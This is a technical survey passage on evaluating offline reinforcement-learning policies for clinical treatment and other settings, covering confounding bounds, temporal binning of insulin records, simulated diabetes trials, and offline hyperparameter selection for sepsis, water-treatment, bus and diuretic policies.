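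Dividing by the standard error measures how precisely the study estimated the gain, not how large the gain is. Adding independent training runs would shrink the standard error and raise the E-value, even if the policy and its benefit stayed the same. Halving the standard error would raise the E-value from 18.37 to about 178. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and reports E-values of 18, 36 and 302, depending on how many runs count as independent.

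A common conversion for continuous outcomes is $RR \approx e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations of the outcome. If the whole gain were a change in disability, $d$ would be about 0.036 and the E-value about 1.2, so even a weak unrecorded factor could explain the result.

Rhee presents the gain as fragile despite passing an E-value check, but the high E-value came from the conversion. Even so, an E-value can't reveal a failure to adjust for recorded severity, because it assumes that the analyst has already adjusted properly for recorded factors.

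### The six-step checklist

Rhee turned these experiences into a checklist for medical studies:

1. Report FQE, and do not rely on direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients before using importance sampling.
3. Calculate an E-value for unrecorded factors.
4. Subtract expected outcomes from the reward and see whether the gain remains.
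5. Compare the result with methods other than reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether findings for subgroups are stable.

The last step exposed one misleading pattern. The estimated gain was larger at hospitals whose physicians agreed less with the policy, but this relationship disappeared after Rhee subtracted the predictions. The fourth step would be more informative with the policy held fixed. The 10% limit in the second step is crude because precision depends on the number of patients. Ten percent of 200 patients is 20, while 1% of the 44,894 patients in the main analysis is about 450.

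Rhee applied the checklist to three widely cited papers, including the AI Clinician study, and found that none reported FQE. No one has yet validated the checklist on other data.

### Hidden confounding and sensitivity bounds

Subtracting predictions only adjusts for severity that the records contain. *Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the records influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, a doctor may withhold an anticoagulant because a patient looks frail, and frail patients also recover less well. If the records don't include frailty, neither FQE nor doubly robust estimation can correct for it.

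An analyst can instead assume a limit on the hidden factor's influence and calculate the range of values the policy could have. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, express the limit as a number $\Gamma$. For two patients with the same recorded history $h$ but different values $u$ and $u'$ of the hidden factor, the odds of receiving treatment $a$ over $a'$ can differ by at most that factor:

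$$\frac{\pi_b(a|h,u)\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u)}{\pi_b(a|h,u')\,/\,\pi_b(a'|h,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma = 1$, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment. At $\Gamma = 2$, it can double the odds.

Suppose doctors give a drug to half of a group of similar patients. The survival rate is 80% among the treated patients and 70% among the untreated. To estimate survival if everyone had the drug, we need to know how the untreated half would have done with it. The treated patients' odds of survival are 4 to 1. With $\Gamma = 2$, the untreated patients' odds with the drug could be between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, which means a survival rate of 67% to 89%. Averaging this with the treated half's 80% gives an overall survival rate of 73% to 84%.

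The same calculation for giving nobody the drug yields 62% to 76%. The ranges overlap, so if $\Gamma$ is 2, the records can't show which policy is better. The ranges separate only when $\Gamma$ is below about 1.7, a threshold that Namkoong and colleagues call the *design sensitivity*. Doctors who know how treatment decisions are made can then judge whether a hidden factor could plausibly be that strong.

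Repeated decisions make the problem much worse. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden factor present in half of patients completely determines whether a patient has a good outcome, and treatment has no effect. With $\Gamma = 2$, doctors treat 59% of patients who have the factor and 41% of those who don't at each decision. Among patients treated every time, 85% have the factor after five decisions and 97% after ten. Even with more records, an evaluation after ten decisions would estimate a success rate of 97% for "always treat" and 3% for "never treat", although the true rate for both is 50%.

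Namkoong and colleagues therefore developed bounds for cases where hidden confounding affects only one known decision. They tested the bounds in a sepsis simulator where a hidden factor influenced the first decision about antibiotics, with a true $\Gamma$ of 5. The bounds correctly favoured early antibiotics for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides all the weights by $\Gamma$, stopped being informative at 1.75. The method still relies on importance weights, and they found that too few records matched the policy beyond about ten decisions.

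Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, derived bounds for processes that continue indefinitely. They used a similar limit on the odds of treatment, but assumed that earlier treatment does not influence the hidden factor. A patient's social circumstances might meet this condition, but frailty that worsens after a bad drug reaction would not. Without a condition like this, the range may become too wide to be useful. Their bounds are *sharp*, meaning every value in the range is consistent with the data and the assumptions. They tested the bounds on very small simulated problems, such as a grid of nine squares with an unrecorded wind.

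*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) extend the approach from evaluating policies to learning them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. But a small enough $\Gamma$ always gives a narrow range, and the right $\Gamma$ can't be determined from the records. For gains as small as those in the stroke registry, the range would probably include zero at a $\Gamma$ only slightly above 1. Kallus and Zhou recommend using these bounds to decide whether to investigate further, collect more data or run a randomised trial, not to replace any of these steps.

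## Errors from the timing of records: simulated diabetes patients

A hidden confounder is usually something nobody recorded, such as a patient's frailty, but researchers can also create one from complete records when they prepare the data. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, while most offline RL algorithms are designed for steps of equal length, with one state and one action in each. Researchers therefore use *temporal resampling*, or binning. They cut each record into windows of, for example, four hours, average the measurements in each window, and combine the treatments into a single action.

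*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 medical studies of offline RL and found that 43 had resampled their data. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which uses four-hour steps. Only three of the 50 studies had tested a policy prospectively on people, and 45 relied on historical records alone. Frost and colleagues used simulated diabetes patients to test what happens when policies trained on resampled records give insulin.

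### One morning under two step lengths

Suppose a patient in intensive care is receiving a continuous infusion of insulin, which lowers blood glucose. The target glucose range is 3.9 to 10 mmol/L, and at 08:00 the infusion is running at 2 units an hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | Glucose is 9.0 |
| 09:15 | Glucose is 14.0 |
| 09:25 | The nurse raises the infusion to 6 units an hour |
| 11:30 | Glucose is 3.6 |
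| 11:35 | The nurse stops the infusion |

A single four-hour step from 08:00 to 12:00 has an average glucose of 8.9, which is in the target range, and an average infusion rate of about 4 units an hour. This hides both out-of-range readings and shows a moderate dose that nobody chose instead of a sharp increase and a complete stop. It also hides the gap of more than two hours between tripling the dose and the next glucose check.

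One-hour steps keep the individual readings. In the next table, the state is the glucose reading from the hour before the action. If that hour has no reading, the state is the most recent earlier one.

| Hour | State: glucose in the previous hour | Action: average insulin rate | Apparent result: glucose in this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | 9.0 | 4.3 | 14.0 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 (carried forward) |
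| 11:00–12:00 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

In the first row, the increase in insulin comes before the high reading that prompted it, so the extra insulin seems to have raised the patient's glucose. In the last row, a cut in insulin seems to cause a low reading. An algorithm trained on many such records could wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose. The middle row shows a decision to stay at 6 units despite a glucose of 14.0, although nobody measured or decided anything during that hour.

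### Look-ahead bias and reversed order

An analyst could instead take the state from the same window as the action. With the four-hour step, the state would then include the glucose of 3.6, which was partly a result of the 6 units an hour. That reading would not yet be available when a policy in use chose the dose.

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026) studied this misalignment in sepsis data. Frost and colleagues write that combining measurements and treatments from one window risks *look-ahead bias*, because measurements made after a treatment starts already reflect its effects. The correction is to take the state from the window immediately before the action. Frost and colleagues also cite the sepsis study and three others as evidence that the choice of step length changes both the policy an algorithm learns and the policy's estimated value.

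The correction stops the algorithm from using future information, but it also produces the reversed order in the table above. Frost and colleagues measured how common such reversals are in the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions at a Boston hospital. They looked for out-of-range readings that staff had followed with a suitable change in insulin. They found 39,342 increases after high readings, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 reductions or stops after low readings, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Even with one-hour windows, the reading and the insulin change fell in the same window more than 70% of the time, so the change appeared to come first.

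If window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart share a one-hour window 77% of the time and a four-hour window 94% of the time. Shortening the window from four hours to one therefore helps only a little. Most pairs fall into different windows only when the window is about as short as the time staff take to react.

### How averaging creates a confounder

Averaging also removes detail from the state. A patient whose glucose stayed at 8.9 all morning and one whose glucose swung from 14.0 to 3.6 end up in the same state, although they need different care. The nurse saw the swings and acted on them, so the missing detail is a confounder.

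Schulam and Saria (2018) isolated this effect in a simulation in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*. They generated a measurement that moved like a weight on a spring, with actions more likely after low readings. They then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 time steps but kept the exact timing of every action. They also gave the model every parameter except the two numbers that described the action's effect. The model still got the sign of one of them wrong when the windows were 20 or 25 steps long. The estimates were accurate when the actions did not depend on earlier readings.

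A larger dataset can't restore the lost detail. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved this for single decisions. Suppose that several histories $h$ become one merged record. The merged data are guaranteed to determine a policy's value only if the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a|h)}{\pi_b(a|h)},$$

which is the weight used in importance sampling, is the same for all of those histories.

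For example, suppose that each patient in a large group has an average glucose of 8.9, but half have steady levels and half have wide swings. Doctors reduced insulin for 10% of the steady patients and 90% of the others, and 60% of the patients whose insulin was reduced did well. An analyst who sees only the averages would estimate that reducing everyone's insulin would lead to a good outcome in 60% of patients. But nine in ten of the reductions were in patients with wide swings, so the records contain little information about how steady patients respond. The true figure could be anywhere from 33% to 78%, and adding more records that give only averages would not narrow that range.

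### The simulated trial

To measure the effect on patients' treatment, Frost and colleagues ran the finished policies in the UVA/Padova simulator, a mathematical model of glucose and insulin in people with type 1 diabetes. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automatic insulin delivery.

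The study used 30 virtual patients, split equally between adults, adolescents and children. Eighteen were for training, six for validation and six for the final test. The state consists of the current glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrate intake, and the action is a new insulin rate. Each run lasts 48 hours but ends early, with a large penalty, if glucose falls below 0.6 or rises above 33.3 mmol/L. Otherwise, the reward depends on how risky the current glucose level is.

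The simulator advances in ten-minute steps. In the regular version, the policy sets a new rate at every step. In the irregular version, each rate lasts for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

An agent trained online in the irregular version played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician. Frost and colleagues chose a saved version of it that reached about 70% to 80% of its best performance. It produced ten million ten-minute steps, or about 190 years of treatment, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the results. They prepared these records in four ways:

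- **Unprocessed:** the records keep the actual decisions and how long each one lasted.
- **Interpolated:** every ten-minute step counts as a new decision, so a rate held for an hour becomes six decisions.
- **Two-hour bins:** the readings and insulin rates are two-hour averages, and the state comes from the window before the action.
- **Four-hour bins:** the same procedure uses four-hour windows.

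Frost and colleagues trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL 50 times each on every version, using different random seeds. They then ran every trained policy 30 times on each of the six test patients.

They also used a simpler task, LavaGap, in which an agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent sees only part of the grid and can move forward, turn or do nothing. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for hitting lava or taking more than 100 steps. In the irregular version, each choice lasts between one and three steps.

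### Performance and safety after deployment

The table compares IQL and CQL with the agent that produced the records.

| Training records | Performance in the simulator | FQE estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Well above the original agent | Fairly accurate |
| Interpolated | Modest gains for IQL, none for CQL | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | No improvement | Much too high |
| Four-hour bins | Worse than the original agent | Much too high |

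The policies trained on four-hour bins scored up to 60% lower than those trained on unprocessed records.

Frost and colleagues also measured the time patients spent in the target range and the proportion of runs that ended early because of extreme glucose. Only training on unprocessed records consistently improved both. Behaviour cloning did especially badly with binned records, and nearly all of its runs ended early. A policy that imitates binned records copies average doses that nobody gave, so it is less cautious than imitating clinicians may seem. The safety results did not exactly match the overall scores. For IQL and CQL, early endings tended to be least common after training on interpolated records, even though patients spent less time in range than with unprocessed records.

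LavaGap gave similar results. In an earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), only agents trained on unprocessed records beat the agent that had produced those records, whether the test used regular or irregular timing. Binning in LavaGap simply drops every second step, so averaging can't explain the loss there.

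The interpolated records contain real readings and real doses, but they misrepresent how often the policy can change the dose. A high insulin rate may be safe for ten minutes but dangerous if it is held for two hours. Policies trained on these records also did worse than expected in the regular version, where they could change the dose every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulated because the policy made twelve decisions in two hours instead of one, and that these errors led to situations missing from the records.

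In the trial, policies trained on four-hour averages had to respond to current readings and make decisions at least every two hours. Their poor results therefore reflect both the errors that binning put into the records and this change in conditions. A ward that consulted such a policy exactly every four hours, using averaged readings, might get better results. Another limitation is that the trial had only six test patients, despite 50 training runs for each combination.

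### Why FQE missed the failures

FQE did not detect the failures caused by binning. It predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times the original agent's for policies that only matched that agent or did worse. A hospital that relied on these estimates could have started a clinical trial of a harmful policy.

The policies and the FQE models had learned from the same altered records. If binning makes a dose look effective, IQL or CQL will favour that dose, and FQE will then give the resulting policy a high value. Frost and colleagues calculated the final estimates from the starting states of new test patients, but this did not reveal the problem because they had fitted the FQE models to the binned training records. FQE was more accurate with interpolated records because they contained no averaged readings or doses.

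A useful next test would be to evaluate the binned policies with FQE on the unprocessed records. Frost and colleagues evaluated each policy only on the kind of records it was trained on, so their results don't show whether this test would catch the failures. They also didn't test importance sampling, which the AI Clinician and OVISS studies used.

### What the virtual patients leave out

In the simulator, Frost and colleagues could prepare the same records in several ways, train a policy on each version and run all the policies on the same patients. Researchers can find reversed events and hidden low readings in hospital records, but they cannot learn from those records how a new policy would have performed.

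The simulation simplifies timing in two ways. The intervals between decisions were random and did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas a nurse checks sooner when a patient looks unwell. Glucose readings also arrived every ten minutes without fail, so the trial did not cover late laboratory results or missing measurements. Frost and colleagues add that their simulated patients had few recorded variables, which may make the policies more sensitive to binning than they would be with a full hospital record.

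The simulated body is also simplified. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026) explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, the same meal had the same effect on glucose at any time of day. A 2017 version added daily changes in insulin sensitivity, but Frost and colleagues cite a 2014 description, so their virtual patients may lack these changes. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* (2022), the simulator also does not model physical activity. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) warns that good results in such a simulator do not guarantee good results in patients, although simulation can rule out poor methods. The trial is therefore good evidence that binning can cause serious failures that FQE misses, but the size of the loss could be quite different in intensive care.

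### Shorter steps

The simplest remedy is to use shorter windows. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours using records of 18,377 intensive care stays. Sun and Tang took each action from the window after the measurements, which avoids look-ahead bias, and trained the policies with BCQ. To compare policies fairly, they converted each policy's doses so they could evaluate it on records with any of the four step lengths.

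Sun and Tang concluded that policies with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable and performed best overall. The evidence for better performance is weak. With a reward of 100 for survival, the clinicians' value was 94.09. For the main training method, the 95% interval included that value in 15 of the 16 combinations of policy and test data. The pattern also changed when they used a different model of the clinicians' behaviour during training. All the estimates came from binned records, so the errors that affected FQE in the diabetes simulator could affect them too.

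Shorter steps also make importance sampling less reliable, because each history has more decisions. When Sun and Tang evaluated policies at the step length used to train them, the effective sample size fell from 306 stays with eight-hour steps to 48 with one-hour steps.

### Explicit elapsed time

Another remedy keeps the original decisions and tells the algorithm how long each one lasted. The model is then a *semi-Markov decision process*. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, showed how to adapt Q-learning methods to it. If an action lasts $k$ units of time, the target becomes

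$$y = \rho + \gamma^k \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\rho$ is the discounted reward collected during that period. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ for every ten minutes, the value of what follows a two-hour decision is multiplied by $0.99^{12}$, or about 0.89. An ordinary algorithm that counts the decision as one step would use 0.99.

Fatemi and colleagues tested this in a grid world where one choice could move an agent one, two or four squares. The ordinary versions of three algorithms incurred an unnecessary penalty because they misjudged how long each route took. The versions that accounted for elapsed time found the best route. But the agents learned by trial and error, not from fixed records.

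The researchers then applied the method to warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, using records of 28,444 patients. Clinic visits were 23 days apart on average. If analysts convert these records to daily steps, about 22 of every 23 apparent decisions are days on which the dose stayed the same. BCQ trained on the daily steps mostly recommended no change. This fits how BCQ works, since a dose change would be at most about 5% as common as no change, and a threshold of 0.1 would usually rule it out. The version that accounted for elapsed time recommended increases and decreases more like the clinicians did. This makes its advice more plausible but doesn't show that patients would do better.

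Fatemi and colleagues also tried adding time to the state as another variable, which seemed easier. Training hardly converged, which they attribute to having too few records for each combination of time and condition.

The simulated diabetes trial gives stronger evidence that elapsed time matters. The unprocessed and interpolated records contain the same readings and doses, and differ only in whether they show which steps were real decisions and how long each one lasted. IQL and CQL did much better with that information.

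### Steps that follow events

With event-based steps, each step begins when an event calls for a decision. Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, built such a dataset from 376,310 insulin decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients. Each glucose check starts a step. The action is whatever staff did to the infusion from five minutes before the check to 30 minutes after it, or until just before the next check if that came sooner. If the rate stayed the same, the action is "maintain", so the data include real decisions to do nothing.

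This arrangement puts most readings before the responses they prompted, since the median response to a high reading took 14 minutes. It also adds no decisions for hours when nobody checked. The state is a list of up to 400 events from the previous week, each with the time since it occurred, so a neural network can tell recent readings from old ones. However, a change made an hour after the last check, perhaps because the patient had stopped eating, would still not count as a separate decision.

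Frost and Harris trained IQL and CQL on these steps, once with a fixed discount of 0.95 per decision and once with a discount of 0.999 per minute. FQE rated all four policies above the clinicians, and IQL with the per-minute discount had the highest estimate. Nobody ran these policies on patients or in a simulator. The two discounts agree when checks are about 51 minutes apart, but after a four-hour gap they are 0.95 and 0.79. The two discounts therefore trained the policies toward somewhat different goals, and the higher estimate does not show which policy would keep more patients in the target range.

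## Choosing settings from logs alone: a water treatment plant

Frost and Harris had four insulin policies and only FQE estimates to compare them. A team that also varies the algorithm, the strength of pessimism and the learning rate can end up with hundreds of policies, and it has to choose one without trying any of them.

Choosing between policies is in one respect easier than evaluating them, because only their order matters. A score that overestimates patients' survival by the same amount for every policy still ranks the best policy first.

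### Why a policy's own Q-values are a poor score

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out a workflow that later studies have followed:

1. Train policies on the records with many different settings.
2. Calculate a score for each policy, using only the records.
3. Run the $k$ policies with the highest scores in the real system and keep the best.

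The easiest score to compute is the average value that the policy's own Q-function, already learned in training, gives to the starting states. But training chose the policy's actions because the same Q-function rated them highly, so an overrated action, like dose B on the heparin ward, also raises the score. Settings that allow more of these errors tend to get higher scores, so picking the highest score can mean picking the least cautious settings.

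Paine and colleagues trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated robot tasks. They used behaviour cloning, CRR (the weighted form of cloning from the NeoRL tests) and D4PG, which has no constraint to keep it near the recorded actions. They then ran every policy 100 times to measure its true value. The policies' own Q-functions overestimated the value of nearly all of them, and D4PG's overestimated the most. By these estimates, D4PG produced the best policy on tasks with a simulated humanoid, but it had actually produced the worst.

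### Rank correlation and regret

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how well a score orders the whole set of policies. If $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s position by score and its position by true value, and there are $n$ policies without ties, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for a reversed one. *Regret at $k$* is the true value of the best policy in the whole set minus the true value of the best among the $k$ policies with the highest scores.

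Suppose a ward has ten heparin policies, and its clinicians keep 65% of patients in range.

| Position by score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share in range, % | 50 | 70 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 66 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 42 |

The score makes one serious error, which is to put the sixth-best policy first and move the five better ones down one place each. The squared differences add up to 30, so the rank correlation is 0.82, which looks good. But the ward would deploy a policy that keeps 50% of patients in range, with a regret of 20 points, although half the candidates were better than its clinicians. Conversely, a score that puts the best policy first and the other nine in reverse order has a correlation of −0.45 and no regret.

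Regret at 2 is zero in the example because the second policy on the list is the best one. To benefit, the ward would have to treat patients under both policies long enough to see which is better.

When Paine and colleagues replaced the policies' own Q-values with FQE, which fits a new Q-function while holding the policy fixed, the overestimates shrank. The rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for cloning and CRR, but it stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. They concluded that policies that stay close to the records are easier to rank as well as safer to train. But pessimism in training doesn't guarantee a good ranking. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) shows a poor correlation between FQE estimates and true performance for policies trained with CQL, and FQE also failed to find CQL's good policies in the NeoRL tests.

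### Selection scores for simulated sepsis patients

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison using a simulator of sepsis treatment. Each simulated patient has four vital signs, may have diabetes, and can receive any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies on records of 10,000 patients, varying the network size, learning rate and training length. They scored the policies on another 10,000 patients, calculated each policy's true value from the simulator, and repeated the procedure ten times.

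| Score | Average rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| FQE | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model of how patients respond | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, built on FQE | 0.64 |
| The policy's own Q-values | below 0.3 |

The learned model's value estimates were close to zero for almost every policy, so they were no use for predicting survival, but they ranked the policies moderately well. The doubly robust estimator ranked policies less well than either of the methods it combines, and the policy it ranked first sometimes had a regret above 0.5. Since survival earned +1 and death −1, a regret of 0.5 means roughly 25 extra deaths per 100 patients, ignoring discounting. With all four evaluation methods, though, the top five policies nearly always included one about as good as the best.

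FQE takes a lot of computation because it needs a new series of Q-functions for every candidate, while importance sampling needs only one model of the clinicians' behaviour. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using importance sampling to make a shortlist and FQE to choose from it. With a shortlist of 24, this gave lower regret than FQE alone and used about a quarter of the FQE computation.

These results are probably better than a hospital could expect. Tang and Wiens generated the main records by choosing treatments at random, so every treatment was common in every kind of patient. Records from real clinicians have large gaps because some treatments are rarely given to some kinds of patient.

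### Evaluation methods have settings too

An analyst who uses FQE to choose a learning rate must first choose FQE's own learning rate, network and number of rounds. Importance sampling usually needs a small probability for actions the policy would not take, which Tang and Wiens set at 0.01. A learned model needs a limit on the length of its simulated histories. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation". The analyst would need the policies' true values to find the FQE settings that rank them correctly, but is using FQE because those values are unavailable.

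Paine and colleagues took their FQE settings from existing code and varied only the number of training steps. Changing the number of steps made little difference, except in one D4PG case where the estimates eventually diverged. They left how to tune FQE as an open problem.

Zhang and Jiang designed a selection method with no hyperparameters that compares the candidates' Q-functions by how consistent they are with the recorded rewards and next states. It worked well on Atari games and other tasks with a few distinct actions. On tasks with continuous actions, the Q-functions from training were too poor to compare, so Zhang and Jiang combined the method with off-policy evaluation. The same idea can also be used to choose settings for FQE, with theoretical guarantees that depend on their own assumptions.

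A hospital can also test its evaluation method on its clinicians' policy, the only one whose results it knows. If FQE estimates patient mortality under that policy at 4% and the recorded rate is 6%, FQE's settings need attention. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the records contain many examples of what clinicians usually do, and the candidate policies matter most where they depart from that.

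### A stand-in for the plant

Engineers could instead use the logs to build a model of the real system, called a *calibration model*, and test the settings on it. Earlier researchers had tested calibration models only on simple simulated tasks. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tried the method with data from a pilot filtration unit at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The plant has no simulator, and safety limits what anyone can try on it.

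The agent in this study did not control the plant. It predicted sensor readings and took no actions. For a sensor with reading $o_t$ at time $t$, its target was the discounted sum of future readings,

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k o_{t+k+1}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one reading a second, this mostly covers the next 100 seconds. Coblin and colleagues used three sensors, which measured the pressure at the membrane and the temperature and cloudiness of the incoming water. They had to choose the learning rate of an agent that would keep learning from live readings. A high rate lets the agent adapt quickly but makes it sensitive to noise.

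A calibration model succeeds if the learning rate that works best in the model also works best on the plant's own data. It doesn't have to forecast the plant accurately, as long as it ranks the settings correctly. The main version compares 142 measurements to find the three recorded moments most similar to the present one, takes the next readings from what followed those moments, and repeats. Because it relies on recorded transitions, it avoids the impossible readings that a neural network can produce when small errors accumulate.

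Coblin and colleagues measured similarity by the plain distance between readings and by a "Laplacian" distance, which treats two moments as close if the plant tends to pass quickly from one to the other. They built five copies of each model, leaving a different fifth of the log out of each, and judged every learning rate pessimistically, by its worst rank among the five.

**Rollout quality.** Starting from one week of logs, the researchers ran each model for 30,000 steps, or more than eight hours of plant time, and compared the results with the recorded sensor data. Both look-up models produced realistic pressure readings, with the Laplacian version closer to the recorded data, but they were less accurate for the other two sensors. Two neural networks did worse, and their output tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps.

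To test sensitivity to the learning rate, the researchers then trained prediction agents at a range of rates, both in the models and on a replay of later plant data, which served as the true result. The look-up models generally ranked the learning rates correctly. The version using plain distance did better than the Laplacian version for temperature and cloudiness, possibly because the researchers had tuned the Laplacian version for pressure. The neural networks' curves did not match the replay.

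Building the model from a year of logs instead of a week gave it a wider range of behaviour but did not consistently make it more accurate. Coblin and colleagues kept every tenth reading from the year, which left 3.2 million, and the model took about ten hours to build on an ordinary processor. They compared each model's output with real readings, using a measure that stretches and compresses the two series in time before matching them. The one-year model was closer for temperature, the one-week model was closer for cloudiness, and neither was clearly better for pressure.

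The last test concerned changing conditions. The researchers trained an agent on the first six months and built a calibration model from the other six. They then looked for the best learning rate for continued training in periods that began one week, one month and three months later. In the replayed data, very low rates worked well after a week but worse later, when the agent had more to relearn. In the calibration model, similar intermediate rates worked best throughout, so it reflected a general need to adapt but not how that need changed between periods. Starting the model from moments that resembled the target month made little difference, even though the researchers found those moments using readings from that month, which an engineer choosing settings in advance would not have.

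The study is a useful proof of concept, but sensor prediction leaves out the hardest part of choosing a control policy. The agent's predictions don't affect the water's temperature, so replaying the log gives the true result. For this task, an engineer could choose a learning rate by replaying recent data, without a calibration model. Replay no longer works once an agent sets chemical doses or cleaning schedules, because the log shows only what followed the operators' choices. A look-up model would then need recorded moments with both similar readings and a similar action. If the operators never tried a certain cleaning schedule, the nearest match would be a different schedule, and the model could make a bad setting look harmless.

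### Shortlisting policies for buses

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Shen, Bi and colleagues trained bus-scheduling policies whose action is to hold a bus briefly at a stop so that buses don't bunch together. Most bus logs contain no deliberate holds, so the researchers treated an unusually long journey between stops as if the bus had been held, because a slow journey and a hold both delay arrival at the next stop.

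To choose settings from logs, they followed the workflow of Paine and colleagues but scored each policy by its own value estimates, a method that had worked badly in the robot tasks. Here the rank correlation between the estimates and true performance was 0.67. The estimates were too low instead of too high, which Shen and colleagues attribute to records that mostly show badly spaced buses.

Some policies had learned to space the buses and others had not, and the score separated these two groups well. That alone could produce the correlation of 0.67. A score that perfectly separated two groups of equal size, but ordered the policies within each group at random, would give a correlation of about 0.75. The result is therefore little evidence that the score can order the good policies.

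The five policies with the highest scores support this. Their variation in the gap between buses ranged from 98 to 125 seconds, and their average hold from 15 to 44 seconds. The best policy overall had a variation of 96 seconds with a 28-second hold, and one of the five nearly matched it, with 98 and 28. An operator would still have to run all five to find that one, and Shen and colleagues suggest doing so on different days. For buses this is a modest burden. Shen and colleagues have so far tested the approach only in a simulator fitted to a route in Chengdu, which also produced the training logs.

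### Repeated splits and a diuretic policy

Medical researchers often train policies on one part of their records and score them on the rest. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues show that the result can depend on how the records are split. Suppose only three histories in a small dataset contain a very good outcome. An even random split puts all three in the same part about a quarter of the time. Then either no algorithm can learn a policy that achieves such outcomes, because the training part has no examples, or the analyst can't recognise one, because the scoring part has none. If 80% of the records are used for training, all three end up in the training part about half the time.

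Their remedy is to split the records at random $K$ times, train and score every setting on each split, and average:

$$\text{score}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat V\big(\pi_{\lambda,k};\, D_k^{\text{valid}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\lambda,k}$ is the policy trained with settings $\lambda$ on split $k$, and $\hat V$ is its estimated value on the remaining records $D_k^{\text{valid}}$. The analyst takes the settings with the highest average and trains a final policy on all the data. Nie and colleagues proved that in some problems a single split has a substantial chance of leading to a bad choice, while the average finds the best settings as the number of splits grows. Averaging removes the luck of the split. It can't remove an error that affects every split, such as confounding.

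*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) builds this method into a pipeline for hospital data. Loop diuretics make the kidneys remove more water, which helps patients whose lungs have filled with fluid. Each day the policy decides whether to give one. The records cover 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed oxygen. The researchers developed the policy on data from 2015 to 2018, using ten random splits, and kept the 2019 data for the final test.

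They scored candidates with weighted importance sampling and rejected any whose effective sample size was below 10% of the validation data. They also treated the definition of a patient's state as a setting, and tried between 20 and 160 groups of similar patients. Where the choice of treatment seemed to matter little to the outcome, the policy deferred to the clinicians. The chosen version had 60 states, and it deferred in 36, recommended the clinicians' more common choice in 22, and departed from that choice in only two.

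On the 2019 data, estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the clinicians, and the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under the clinicians, with an interval for the reduction of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. The effective sample sizes were about 3,170 for the full data and 550 for this subgroup, far larger than in most of the sepsis studies, largely because the policy rarely disagreed with the clinicians.

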